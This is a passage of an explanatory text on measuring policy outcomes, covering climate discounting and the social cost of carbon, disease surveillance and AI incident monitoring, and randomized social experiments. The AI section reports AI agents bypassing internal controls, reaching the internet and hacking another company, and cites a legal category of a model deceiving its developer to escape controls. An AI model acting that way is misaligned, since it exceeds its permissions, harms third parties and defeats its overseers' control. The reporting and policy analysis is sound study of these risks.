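Here $\rho$ is how much less a person's welfare counts each year merely because it comes later, $g$ is the growth rate of consumption per person, and $\eta$ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If our descendants will be much richer than we are, a dollar will matter less to them than to us.

In a 2006 review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern set $\rho$ at 0.1 percent to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. He saw no moral reason to count people for less because they are born later. With $\eta$ at 1 and growth of 1.3 percent, his discount rate was 1.4 percent, which makes the $1,000 worth $249 today. The 2016 version of DICE has $\rho$ at 1.5 percent and $\eta$ at 1.45, so growth of 2 percent gives a rate of 4.4 percent and a value of about $13.

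Nordhaus chose his numbers to match the returns on investments. He argued that if a factory or school earns 5 percent and a climate policy earns 2, future generations would gain more from the factory or school. Stern's supporters reply that market returns reflect what living people want for themselves, and that nobody has to pass the profits on to the victims of climate change. Economists cannot use data on returns to settle how much an unborn person's welfare should count.

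### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the present value of all the damage that one extra tonne of carbon dioxide will cause. To calculate it, an economist runs a model twice, once with an extra pulse of emissions, and adds up the difference in damage for each year, $\Delta D_t$, per extra tonne:

$$\mathrm{SCC}=\sum_t\frac{\Delta D_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

American agencies have to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations. In 2007 a federal appeals court ruled that they could not treat the benefit of lower carbon emissions as zero when setting fuel economy standards. In 2010 the government published its first common set of values for that benefit, using DICE and two similar models. For emissions in that year, the value was $5 a tonne at a 5 percent discount rate, $21 at 3 percent and $35 at 2.5 percent. Agencies used $21 as their main estimate.

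| Year issued | Dollars per tonne | What the government changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 21 | First values, counting worldwide damage at 3 percent |
| 2013 | About 37 | Updated versions of the same three models |
| 2017 | About 1 to 7 | Counted only damage within the United States, at 7 and 3 percent |
| 2021 | 51 | Went back to worldwide damage at 3 percent |
| 2023 | 190 | New damage estimates, at 2 percent |

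The figures are for emissions in different years and are not all in the same year's dollars, but inflation explains little of the range. A tonne emitted in 2020 was valued at a few dollars under one president and $190 under the next. Most of the last increase came from using a lower discount rate. One of the models behind the 2023 figure produced a value of $80 at a 3 percent rate and $185 at 2 percent.

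On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump disbanded the group that had set common dollar values for greenhouse gas emissions. In May the White House told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on these emissions except where a statute plainly requires one. A rule that raises emissions can now pass a cost-benefit test that leaves out the damage they cause, which has the same effect as valuing that damage at zero.

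In 2009, Britain stopped using estimates of climate damage to value carbon emissions. Its officials take the national emissions target as given and calculate the cost per tonne of the most expensive cut needed to meet it, which was about £240 in 2020. This avoids guessing the damage in 2150, but it cannot show whether the target is a good one.

### Damage functions

In 2013 the economist Robert Pindyck called integrated assessment models "close to useless" for analyzing policy. He argued that economists had made up their damage functions with no theory or data behind them. Nordhaus had himself attacked the computer world models of the early 1970s for their lack of data. He calibrated DICE to a survey of published damage estimates, which covered mostly modest warming, and added 25 percent for whatever they had left out. The squared term extends the curve to temperatures that no human society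 has experienced. The economist Martin Weitzman proposed another curve that was similar at low temperatures but reached a 50 percent loss at 6°C, and no existing data could show which was right.

Modelers reply that regulators need a number, and that refusing to calculate one usually means using zero. With a model, people who want to change the assumptions can at least see them. Pindyck suggested asking experts for their opinions about a possible catastrophe instead, but many experts would base those opinions on the models.

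His criticism led to better work. The 2023 American estimate drew on studies of how heat had affected deaths, harvests and energy use, including death records from dozens of countries. Such studies replace a guess with evidence for some kinds of damage, but they leave out others, such as mass migration, and provide little evidence about a world several degrees warmer.

The evidence can also be wrong. In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research projected in *Nature* that average income in mid-century would be 19 percent lower than without climate change, whatever happened to emissions. They based the estimate on weather and economic growth in more than 1,600 regions. A network of central banks built their results into the scenarios that banks use to test their exposure to climate risk.

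In August 2025 Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang showed that faulty economic data from Uzbekistan had distorted the results. Removing the country reduced the projected loss in 2100 under high emissions from 62 to 23 percent. Christof Schötz showed separately that the Potsdam team had understated the uncertainty by treating neighboring regions as independent. Kotz and his colleagues corrected the data and changed their method. Their new estimate of the mid-century loss was 17 percent, but the likely range had widened from 11–29 percent to 6–31 percent. They judged the changes too large for a correction and retracted the paper in December 2025.

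Critics could find the error because the data and code were public, and the authors acknowledged it. But peer review had missed it, and the critique appeared sixteen months after publication, when central banks were already using the numbers. Atmospheric chemists had several independent ways to check ozone loss, while economists estimating damage often depend on the same few sets of regional accounts.

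### Carbon removal and hidden values

A larger class of integrated assessment models omits the damage function. Researchers set a temperature limit and use these models to find the cheapest way to meet it. Sabine Fuss and her colleagues found in 2014 that 101 of the 116 available scenarios with a good chance of staying below 2°C relied on removing carbon dioxide from the air on a large scale. In most of them, this meant growing crops, burning them for energy and burying the carbon, a method that hardly anyone was using at the time.

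Discounting helps explain why models that minimize cost produce scenarios with high emissions now and carbon removal later. At a 5 percent discount rate, spending $500 to remove a tonne of carbon dioxide in fifty years counts as about $44 today. Critics such as Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters called this a gamble with other people's future, because the scenarios made weak policies look compatible with a strict climate target.

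Modelers answer that a scenario shows what would follow from its assumptions and is not a forecast. They have also built alternatives. In 2018 Arnulf Grubler and colleagues published a path to 1.5°C that needed no such crop-burning power plants, because it cut the world's energy use by about 40 percent by 2050. That path depends on changes in people's behavior that may not happen. Planting trees already removes substantial amounts of carbon, but the Global Carbon Project estimates that newer methods remove less in a year than fossil fuels emit in 30 minutes. Lowering the temperature by a tenth of a degree would require removing roughly 220 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about five years of emissions. Forster and colleagues add that removal may not reverse a large overshoot as neatly as this calculation implies.

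Some of the models' value judgments are harder to find than the discount rate. In 1995 a draft IPCC chapter caused an uproar because it valued lives according to income, counting a death in a rich country up to fifteen times as much as a death in a poor one. Officials from developing countries objected. The 2023 American estimate of the social cost of carbon also scales the value of a life to national income, though in a milder form. Germany's environment agency is more open about how it weighs the welfare of later generations. In 2020 it published two values for a tonne of carbon dioxide, €195 if that welfare counts for 1 percent less each year and €680 if it counts equally.

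### Pledges, lawsuits and emissions

Temperature targets and carbon budgets have given governments a common scale. Countries write their own pledges under the Paris Agreement, in different forms and with different base years, but analysts can still add them up and convert the total into degrees of warming. Courts also use these targets and budgets. In 2021 Germany's constitutional court compared the national climate law with a budget of 6.7 billion tonnes of CO2, which government advisers had calculated as the country's share by population. The law would have let Germany use up nearly all of it by 2030, and the court ordered legislators to plan the emissions cuts after that date. In 2025 the International Court of Justice treated 1.5°C as the main temperature goal that countries had agreed on.

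Emissions have not followed the path that the targets imply. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme concluded that the world can no longer avoid exceeding 1.5°C. In its best remaining scenario, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that this scenario would require countries to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 45 percent between 2025 and 2035, while their pledges add up to 11 to 15 percent.

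The agency also had to replace the 1.5°C scenario it used to assess pledges, which assumed that deep cuts had started in 2020. The pledges for 2035 would have fallen short of that scenario by 25 billion tonnes a year. They fall short of the new one by 16 billion, according to the agency's text in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The revision was reasonable because past emissions can't be cut, but it reduced the official gap by about a third without any further action by countries.

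Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reports that the UN agency projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies. According to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026), total carbon dioxide emissions will reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026. But they grew by only 0.3 percent a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7 percent in the decade before. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause. The UN agency sees evidence that climate policies have helped. Cheaper technology has clearly helped too, and researchers can't separate the two effects because they have no world without a temperature target to compare with.

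## Disease surveillance and the reporting of AI incidents

Health officials in the 1830s began by counting deaths. Unlike climate negotiators, who had a physical theory of warming before they chose a limit, they had no sound theory of infection, and the aim of protecting the public's health gave them little guidance.

Authorities had long kept records of disease for narrower purposes. *Woods and Russell, Hill, and the emergence of medical statistics* describes the London Bills of Mortality, which parish clerks published weekly from 1603 and originally gave early warning of plague. In 1741 Rhode Island ordered tavern keepers to report contagious disease among their customers, according to *The Past, Present, and Future of Public Health Surveillance*. England set up civil registration of births, marriages and deaths in 1837, and the statistician William Farr joined the registration office two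 years later.

### Farr's death statistics

Farr complained that doctors had three or four names for the same disease and used the same name for several diseases. He thought standard names were as important to his work as weights and measures to physics, so he drew up a list of causes of death for registrars to use. Some groupings were crude. *Mapmaking and Mapthinking* notes that his office classed cancer as a "Sporadic Disease of Uncertain or Variable Seat".

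By the end of the 1850s Farr also had a standard for a healthy population, which *The Governance of Standard-Setting to Improve Health* credits as an early tool for measuring excess deaths. The standard was the death rate in England's healthiest districts, about 17 per 1,000 people each year. By this standard, a district of 100,000 people with 2,700 deaths in a year had 1,000 excess deaths. The rate was only the best that existing districts had achieved, but it let Farr measure how unhealthy a place was without knowing why.

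Farr wrongly blamed cholera on bad air. His finding that death rates fell steadily with height above the Thames seemed to confirm this. The physician John Snow suspected the water. In 1854 two companies supplied neighboring houses in south London, one with water from a sewage-polluted stretch of the Thames and the other with water from farther upstream. Snow used death records from Farr's office to find the addresses of the dead, then found out which company supplied each house. There were 1,263 deaths in the 40,046 houses with polluted water, or 315 per 10,000 houses, and 98 deaths in the 26,107 houses supplied by the other company, or 38 per 10,000. Snow could use Farr's records to test the water explanation this way only because he also knew how many houses each company served. After another epidemic in 1866, Farr accepted that water spread the disease.

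### Langmuir's definition of surveillance

Until the 1950s, surveillance in medicine meant watching people exposed to a dangerous disease (*Etymologia*, 2015). Alexander Langmuir, the chief epidemiologist at what is now the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), applied the word to diseases instead. In 1963 he defined surveillance as continued watchfulness over where a disease occurs and how it is changing, by systematically collecting, consolidating and evaluating reports and regularly sending them to everyone who needs to know. He left disease control to others, but three years later the World Health Organization (WHO) included it in its own definition, according to *A Population Health Surveillance Theory*.

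Disease surveillance is a cycle of defining a case, collecting reports, analyzing them, acting on the findings and giving feedback to the people who reported. Each step can fail. When investigators followed up reports of malaria in the American South in the late 1940s, they could confirm very few, because doctors had been calling other fevers malaria.

Polio vaccination in 1955 shows the cycle working. Two weeks after the United States licensed the first vaccine, health officers reported paralysis in six vaccinated children. All six had received vaccine made by Cutter Laboratories, which withdrew it the next day at the government's request. Langmuir then set up a national unit that collected cases from every state and sent the results back almost daily. The reports showed that the danger came mainly from Cutter's vaccine, so doctors could keep using other manufacturers' vaccines. Cutter's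 vaccine contained live virus, which paralyzed about 200 people and killed 10.

### Ways of finding cases

Most countries rely on passive surveillance, in which a health department waits for doctors and laboratories to report cases. This is cheap but misses patients who never see a doctor and cases that busy doctors don't report. In active surveillance, officials call clinics or go door to door looking for cases, which finds more but costs much more.

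Sentinel surveillance gives up complete coverage for better data from a few places. In the American influenza system, selected clinics report each week how many patients they saw and how many had a fever with a cough or sore throat. The CDC can use the two counts to calculate the share of patients with these symptoms.

Wastewater surveillance can detect infections even when nobody sees a doctor. In 2013 Israeli laboratories found wild poliovirus in sewage although nobody was paralyzed. The government gave around a million children an extra vaccine and stopped the spread. Because sewage tests can't identify who is infected, officials had to offer the vaccine to children in general.

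### Why most alarms can be false

Any of these methods can miss real cases or flag false ones. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a test detects, and specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it correctly clears. Positive predictive value, which also figured in the COMPAS dispute, is the share of alarms that are real. If a share $p$ of people have the condition,

$$PPV=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times p}{\text{sensitivity}\times p+(1-\text{specificity})(1-p)}$$

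Suppose a condition affects 1 person in 10,000, and a test for it has 90 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity. In a city of a million people, 100 have the condition and the test finds 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 999,900 people, or 9,999. About 99 percent of the 10,089 positive results are therefore false.

Health departments usually deal with this by testing again. If a second test is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's, it flags 81 of the 90 real cases and only about 100 of the false ones, which raises the positive predictive value to 45 percent. The first test can therefore be cheap and imprecise, as long as there are enough staff to follow up on its positive results.

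### Smallpox

When WHO began its final campaign against smallpox in 1967, it planned to vaccinate at least 80 percent of the population in every affected country. Governments reported about 130,000 cases that year. Later estimates put the true number at 10 to 15 million, so passive reporting was finding roughly 1 percent of cases.

The main alternative to mass vaccination came from a shortage of vaccine. In December 1966 the American doctor William Foege had too little to cover eastern Nigeria, so he asked missionaries with radios to report any smallpox cases in their areas. His team vaccinated the people around each patient and in places where the disease was likely to spread next. Smallpox disappeared from the region within about six months, although fewer than half the people there had been vaccinated.

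WHO gradually made this the main strategy, and it required far better surveillance. In October 1973 health workers in two Indian states searched villages for about a week each and found nearly 10,000 cases, many times the number they had expected from routine reports. Later they offered rewards to anyone who reported a case. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

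The disease suited the method unusually well. It infected only people, produced a rash that a villager could recognize from a picture, and spread slowly enough for a team to arrive in time. The vaccine worked even a few days after exposure. Earlier mass vaccination had also reduced the number of outbreaks to contain. During the final campaign, some teams in South Asia vaccinated people by force.

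### Google Flu Trends

Counting cases is slow, so researchers look for faster, indirect signals. In 2009 Jeremy Ginsberg and colleagues at Google and the CDC reported in *Nature* that web searches could track influenza. They compared 50 million common search queries with the CDC's sentinel data and kept the 45 that together fit best. Their model had a single input:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\beta_0+\beta_1\log\frac{Q}{1-Q}$$

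$Q$ is the share of searches that used one of the 45 queries, and $P$ is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness. The model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures on data not used for fitting, and Google could produce the estimates one to two weeks sooner than the CDC could produce its figures.

The model then missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came in spring, and Google revised it. At the peak of the 2012–13 season, the revised model estimated more than twice as much flu-like illness as the CDC found. In *Science* in 2014, David Lazer and colleagues showed that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks since August 2011. Projecting forward from the CDC's two-week-old reports gave an average error of 0.311, compared with 0.486 for Google's model. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232, so the search data did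 contain useful information.

Lazer and colleagues suggested two causes. Google had picked from 50 million queries to fit only 1,152 data points, so some queries matched by coincidence. Its engineers had already removed searches about high school basketball, whose season overlaps with flu season. Google also kept changing its search engine, for example by suggesting related health terms, so people's searches could change even when their health didn't. The model needed regular correction using the slow count it was meant to improve on. Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

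### Databases of AI incidents

Several researchers now want to monitor AI the way health departments monitor disease. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supports this idea by citing existing systems for reporting aircraft accidents, vehicle defects and reactions to vaccines. The closest equivalent for AI is currently a set of databases built mainly from news stories.

The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone, and editors review them before publication. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) gives the database's case definition as real-world harms or near harms caused by AI systems. The database had 657 incidents in May 2024 and 1,200 by October 2025. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers news reports about AI incidents and about hazards, meaning potential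 dangers.

The number of incidents in such a database, $C$, depends on three things:

$$C=E\times h\times q$$

The number of reported incidents is the product $E \times h \times q$, where $E$ is how much people use the systems, $h$ is the harm per use, and $q$ is the chance that a harm gets reported. If use triples, each use becomes half as dangerous, and journalists become twice as likely to cover a failure, the count triples even though the technology has become safer. Readers therefore cannot infer the harm per use from the count alone.

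Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tested the AI Incident Database against California's better records of self-driving car collisions. California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. From 2019 to early 2025, the database never recorded more than 4 incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The two series were only weakly correlated (0.12). When the researchers used each series to sort months into phases such as rapid expansion or decline, the results agreed in 15 percent of months, compared with about 10 percent expected by chance.

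Part of the gap is harmless, because state records include minor bumps that no newspaper would cover, and the database also covers other states. The poor agreement on trends is a more serious problem, because someone using the database to judge whether self-driving cars were becoming more dangerous would have learned almost nothing. Counts also need to be adjusted for mileage. Incidents per mile appeared to fall while the raw count stayed flat, although the decline was small enough to be due to chance.

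For most AI systems, nobody publishes a measure of use equivalent to miles driven. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tried to construct one for chatbots and self-harm in the United States. They asked how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when users sought support. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries in 2024 and 12 in 2025. But two of the 2025 entries covered many cases at once, including an OpenAI statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts. Counting people rather than entries raised the 2025 figure from 12 to between 10,000 and 110,000.

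They therefore started from exposure. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published test results from which Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often its models responded badly. Applying these figures to all American chatbot users gave the following estimates:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
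| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

Harm per conversation fell by almost half, while total harm rose by two-thirds. A regulator who saw only one of these figures might conclude that the problem was going away (from the rate) or that safety training was failing (from the total).

The totals are rough. OpenAI's tests used deliberately difficult conversations, so they probably overstate how often ordinary ones went wrong, and other companies' chatbots may behave differently. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues gave only a 59 percent probability to their conclusion that use was growing while harm per use declined. They could not reach a conclusion for cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

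Indirect measures of exposure have the same weakness as flu searches. Abraham and colleagues estimated how widely people use deepfake software by counting the stars, a kind of public bookmark, that eight projects had received on GitHub. A star does not show that anyone used the software, let alone that they used it for fraud.

### Legal duties to report

Mandatory reports could fill some of these gaps. The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties, one for AI systems in "high-risk" uses such as hiring and one for the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the first as an early warning system that should help authorities spot harmful patterns. But A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that in July 2026 the EU postponed its main rules for high-risk systems to fixed later dates. The duty for general-purpose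 models therefore matters more for now.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists three US states with incident-reporting laws for the most advanced AI models: California, New York and Illinois. *California SB 53* (2025) came first and inspired the others. New York opened its registration portal in November 2026, and Illinois's law starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

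| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Providers, and to some extent users | 15 days, less for the gravest incidents | Rules for these systems begin in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Providers | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
| California | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
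| New York | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2027 |

The EU counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. California's definition is much narrower. Loss of control of a model or theft of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the term covers only events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls is the only kind of incident that counts without actual harm, and it must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

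In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. State officials said the incident did not meet California's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). No general federal duty to report applied either. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a company that discovers alarming behavior in testing may have no clear obligation to tell anyone unless the behavior leads to something like a data breach or a loss for investors. OpenAI later asked California to strengthen its law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In November the state's attorney general sued the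 company over the hack (CalMatters, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*).

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, calls for mandatory reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases and some legal protection for companies that report early. A wider definition of a reportable incident would catch more real dangers but also produce more unimportant reports. The state would need investigators to sort them, or it would have the same problem as the test with 10,089 alarms.

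Much of what the states learn will stay confidential. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and from January 2027 its emergency services office will publish only an anonymized annual summary. This breaks Langmuir's cycle at the last step, because a developer may never learn that a rival has had the same failure. Secrecy is justified because attackers could use a detailed report to repeat an incident, but a restricted channel could let developers learn from each other's failures while keeping the details from attackers.

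The laws also depend on a company being able to report incidents, but the developer of an open model may never find out what people do with it. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue for independent reporting that covers open models and the agents people build with them. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that freely available models, running on ordinary local machines, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

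A fixed group of hospitals, schools and small businesses could serve as sentinel sites, recording how often they use AI for certain tasks and how often it goes wrong, whichever company made the model. They would miss rare disasters, but they would supply the number of uses needed to calculate a failure rate, which news reports and legally required reports leave out.

### Harms without a case

A case must have a date and, usually, an identifiable victim. Suppose AI makes most office workers slightly worse at writing, or officials pay less attention to letters from the public because so many are machine-written. Neither change has a date or an identifiable victim, so neither would enter a database or meet a legal definition of an incident. Gradual disempowerment would consist largely of such changes. Mengesha and colleagues note that news-based databases favor sudden, dramatic events over slow,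 widespread ones, and they recommend surveys and data from AI companies for harms too diffuse to report one by one.

Epidemiologists faced the same difficulty with air pollution. Doctors did not write it on death certificates, because no examination could show that dirty air had caused a particular heart attack. Douglas Dockery and colleagues followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. In 1993 they reported that, after allowing for smoking and other differences, the death rate was 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest. This was good evidence that air pollution had killed many people, although the study could not identify which ones.

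A study of AI could compare towns, schools or occupations that use it to different degrees and follow the same outcome in each, such as writing skill or how often officials change a decision after a complaint. Companies' usage data could help measure exposure, but researchers would still have to choose the outcome in advance. People who take up AI early also differ from others in income, education and many other ways, and these differences are a bigger problem when a study compares six cities rather than six hundred.

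Such studies also need people with little exposure. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out in 1985 that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, comparisons between people would suggest that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Smoking would cause most of the deaths, but only genes would explain why some smokers fell ill and others didn't.

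## Randomized social experiments and program evaluation

Epidemiologists usually have to compare people who happen to have had different exposures, but a government running a program can choose at random who gets it. American officials began doing this on a large scale in the late 1960s, when the War on Poverty had left them with expensive programs and little idea whether they worked.

### Head Start and the demand for results

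President Lyndon Johnson declared the War on Poverty in January 1964. The next year his new antipoverty agency adopted a definition of poverty by Mollie Orshansky, an economist at the Social Security Administration. Families spent about a third of their income on food, so she set the poverty line at roughly three times the cost of a cheap but adequate diet. Officials could now count the poor, but they could not tell from a falling count whether their programs or a booming economy had caused it.

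In 1965 Johnson also ordered federal agencies to adopt planning-programming-budgeting, a method the Defense Department used to choose between weapons. Each agency had to state its goals, list ways of reaching them, and compare the costs and results. Antipoverty officials knew what they spent and how many people they served, but had hardly any data on results.

Head Start, a preschool program for poor children, enrolled over half a million in its first summer. The government hired the Westinghouse Learning Corporation and Ohio University to find out whether the benefits lasted. They compared former Head Start pupils in the first three grades with children who had not attended. *Research Offers Competing Data on Effectiveness* (Jacobson, 2007) reports that the gains visible in first grade had disappeared by second or third. In February 1969, with only preliminary results available, President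 Nixon told Congress that Head Start's long-term effect "appears to be extremely weak". *The Politics of Evaluation* (Williams and Evans, 1969) describes the controversy that followed in Congress, the executive branch and the universities.

Critics objected that the comparison children may have been less disadvantaged from the start. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Albert Erlebacher argued in 1970 that matching the two groups could not fully correct for this. Suppose Head Start has no effect, its pupils come from a group that averages 90 on a test, and the other children come from a group that averages 100. To make the comparison fair, an evaluator looks only at children who scored 95 beforehand. If a fifth of the variation in scores is luck, the Head Start pupils who scored 95 have a true average of 94, and the others have a true average of 96. On the next test, Head Start appears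 to have lowered its pupils' scores by two points. The Westinghouse researchers had no earlier test scores and adjusted for family background instead, but that is also an imperfect measure. Economists later showed that the bias could make the program look either worse or better than it was, depending on how local centers had chosen the children.

### Campbell's case for experiments

Campbell (1969), in *Reforms as Experiments*, urged governments to try out new programs and keep only those that worked. He thought most programs never got a usable evaluation, and that officials had good reason to prefer this. They had promised that their reforms would succeed, so they could lose their jobs over an honest evaluation. Campbell suggested that politicians should commit to solving a problem rather than to a particular solution. They would try Policy A for five years and switch to Policy B if nothing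 improved.

Campbell's main example was a crackdown on speeding in Connecticut. Traffic deaths fell from 324 in 1955 to 284 in 1956, and the governor credited the crackdown with saving 40 lives. But deaths varied from year to year, and the governor had acted after a record high. The year after a record is usually lower whatever anyone does. Campbell concluded that the crackdown had done some good, but that at least part of the drop would have happened anyway.

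He wanted governments to assign programs at random where possible and otherwise to use the best available substitute. One substitute, regression discontinuity, compares people or places just above and just below a cutoff. The University of Maryland's *Assessing the Evaluations of Early Childhood Education Programs* describes how Jens Ludwig and Douglas Miller applied it to Head Start. In 1965 federal officials helped the 300 poorest counties apply for grants, so Ludwig and Miller compared counties just poor enough to get that help with counties that narrowly missed it. In the counties that got help, fewer young children died from causes that Head Start's health services could have prevented, a benefit the Westinghouse tests could not have detected.

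### What randomization does

Statisticians describe the effect of a program with potential outcomes. Let $Y_i(1)$ be what happens to person $i$ with the program and $Y_i(0)$ what happens without it. The effect on her is the difference, but nobody can ever observe both. Researchers therefore usually try to estimate the average treatment effect:

$$\mathrm{ATE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)\big]$$

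Suppose four unemployed people could take a training course, and we somehow know what each would earn per week either way:

| | Without training | With training | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | $400 | $450 | $50 |
| Eli | $300 | $400 | $100 |
| Fay | $200 | $300 | $100 |
| Gus | $100 | $250 | $150 |

The average effect is $100. If Dana and Eli are the keenest and sign up, an evaluator sees trainees earning $425 on average and the others earning $150, and concludes that training is worth $275. In general, with $D=1$ for people who take the program,

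$$E[Y\mid D=1]-E[Y\mid D=0]=\underbrace{E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid D=1]}_{\text{effect on participants}}+\underbrace{E[Y(0)\mid D=1]-E[Y(0)\mid D=0]}_{\text{selection bias}}$$

Here the effect on Dana and Eli is $75, and the other $200 is selection bias, because even without training they would have earned $200 more than Fay and Gus.

A lottery removes this bias on average. There are six ways to pick two trainees out of four, and they produce earnings differences of $275, $175, $100, $100, $25 and −$75, which average $100. Any one draw can be badly wrong with only four people, but the error shrinks as more people take part, and researchers can calculate its likely size.

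The calculation also assumes that one person's treatment does not affect anyone else, so Dana would earn $400 without training whether or not Eli is trained. This assumption fails if they are applying for the same job.

A trial measures a program only against whatever the control group gets instead. The U.S. government began a randomized trial of Head Start in 2002 with nearly 5,000 children, and most of the early gains in learning had faded by the end of first grade. But about a third of the control children had attended other preschools, so the trial did not simply compare Head Start with staying at home.

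### The negative income tax experiments

The first large social experiments tested a guaranteed income. Under a negative income tax, a family with earnings $E$ receives $G-tE$, where $G$ is the guarantee and $t$ is the rate at which the payment shrinks. With a guarantee of $4,000 and a rate of 50 percent, a family earning $3,000 would receive $2,500, and payments would stop at earnings of $8,000. Opponents expected people to quit their jobs. Heather Ross, a graduate student in economics at MIT, proposed an experiment to find out, and the federal government eventually paid for four:

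| Place | Start | Families | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania | 1968 | About 1,300 | Two-parent families in cities |
| Iowa and North Carolina | 1970 | About 800 | Rural families |
| Seattle and Denver | 1970 | About 4,800 | One- and two-parent families |
| Gary, Indiana | 1971 | About 1,800 | Black families, many headed by single mothers |

Researchers assigned families at random to a control group or to one of several combinations of $G$ and $t$, usually for three years. In 1985 the economist Philip Robins combined the results and found that husbands reduced their work by the equivalent of about two full-time weeks a year, wives and single mothers by about three, and young people by about four. Some of this measured reduction was underreporting, since families on the program got more money if they reported lower earnings. Checks against official records showed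 that some families had reported less than they earned.

The most politically damaging finding came from sociologists working on the Seattle and Denver experiment, who reported that the payments had raised couples' separation rate by roughly half. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had championed a guaranteed income in the Nixon White House, said in 1978 that he had been wrong about it. In 1990 Glen Cain and Douglas Wissoker reanalyzed the data. Some families had also received job counseling and training, and the original study had included couples without children, who would not have been eligible under most proposals. After separating these groups, they found no clear effect of the payments on divorce. The original researchers defended their result, but Congress had dropped the idea of a guaranteed income long before.

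Randomization gave good evidence about hours of work, which the experiments were designed to measure. The divorce estimate, however, depended on many later choices about whom to include, which randomization did not settle. Studying a few hundred families scattered across a city also could not show how employers or wages would respond if everyone were eligible. In the 1970s, a Canadian experiment came closer to testing this by offering a guaranteed income to everyone in the small town of Dauphin, Manitoba. The economist Evelyn Forget later found that hospital admissions there fell by 8.5 percent relative to those of similar people elsewhere, but the town had not been chosen at random.

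### LaLonde's test and Rossi's law

Experiments are slow and expensive, so economists hoped that statistical adjustment could substitute for them. In 1986 Robert LaLonde checked this against the experimental results of National Supported Work, a program that had given temporary jobs to randomly chosen former prisoners, former drug addicts, school dropouts and mothers on welfare. In the experiment, the program raised men's later earnings by about $900 a year.

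LaLonde then discarded the control group and replaced it with men from national surveys, as an evaluator without an experiment would have to. Men in one survey earned over $15,000 a year more than the participants, so a simple comparison made the program seem to have greatly reduced earnings. Standard adjustments narrowed the gap, but the estimates still ranged from large losses to gains, depending on the method and the comparison group. Without the experiment, an evaluator would not have known which estimate to believe. In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba came close to the experimental estimate with a newer matching method, but Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd later showed that their success depended on which participants they included.

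Better-designed evaluations also tended to find smaller effects. In 1987 the sociologist Peter Rossi proposed an "iron law" that the expected net effect of a large social program is zero. His "stainless steel law" added that the better designed an evaluation is, the more likely it is to find no effect. He was partly joking, but he drew on decades of disappointing results. He attributed them to programs based on a mistaken idea of the problem and to local offices that didn't deliver programs as designed.

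### Gains at other people's expense

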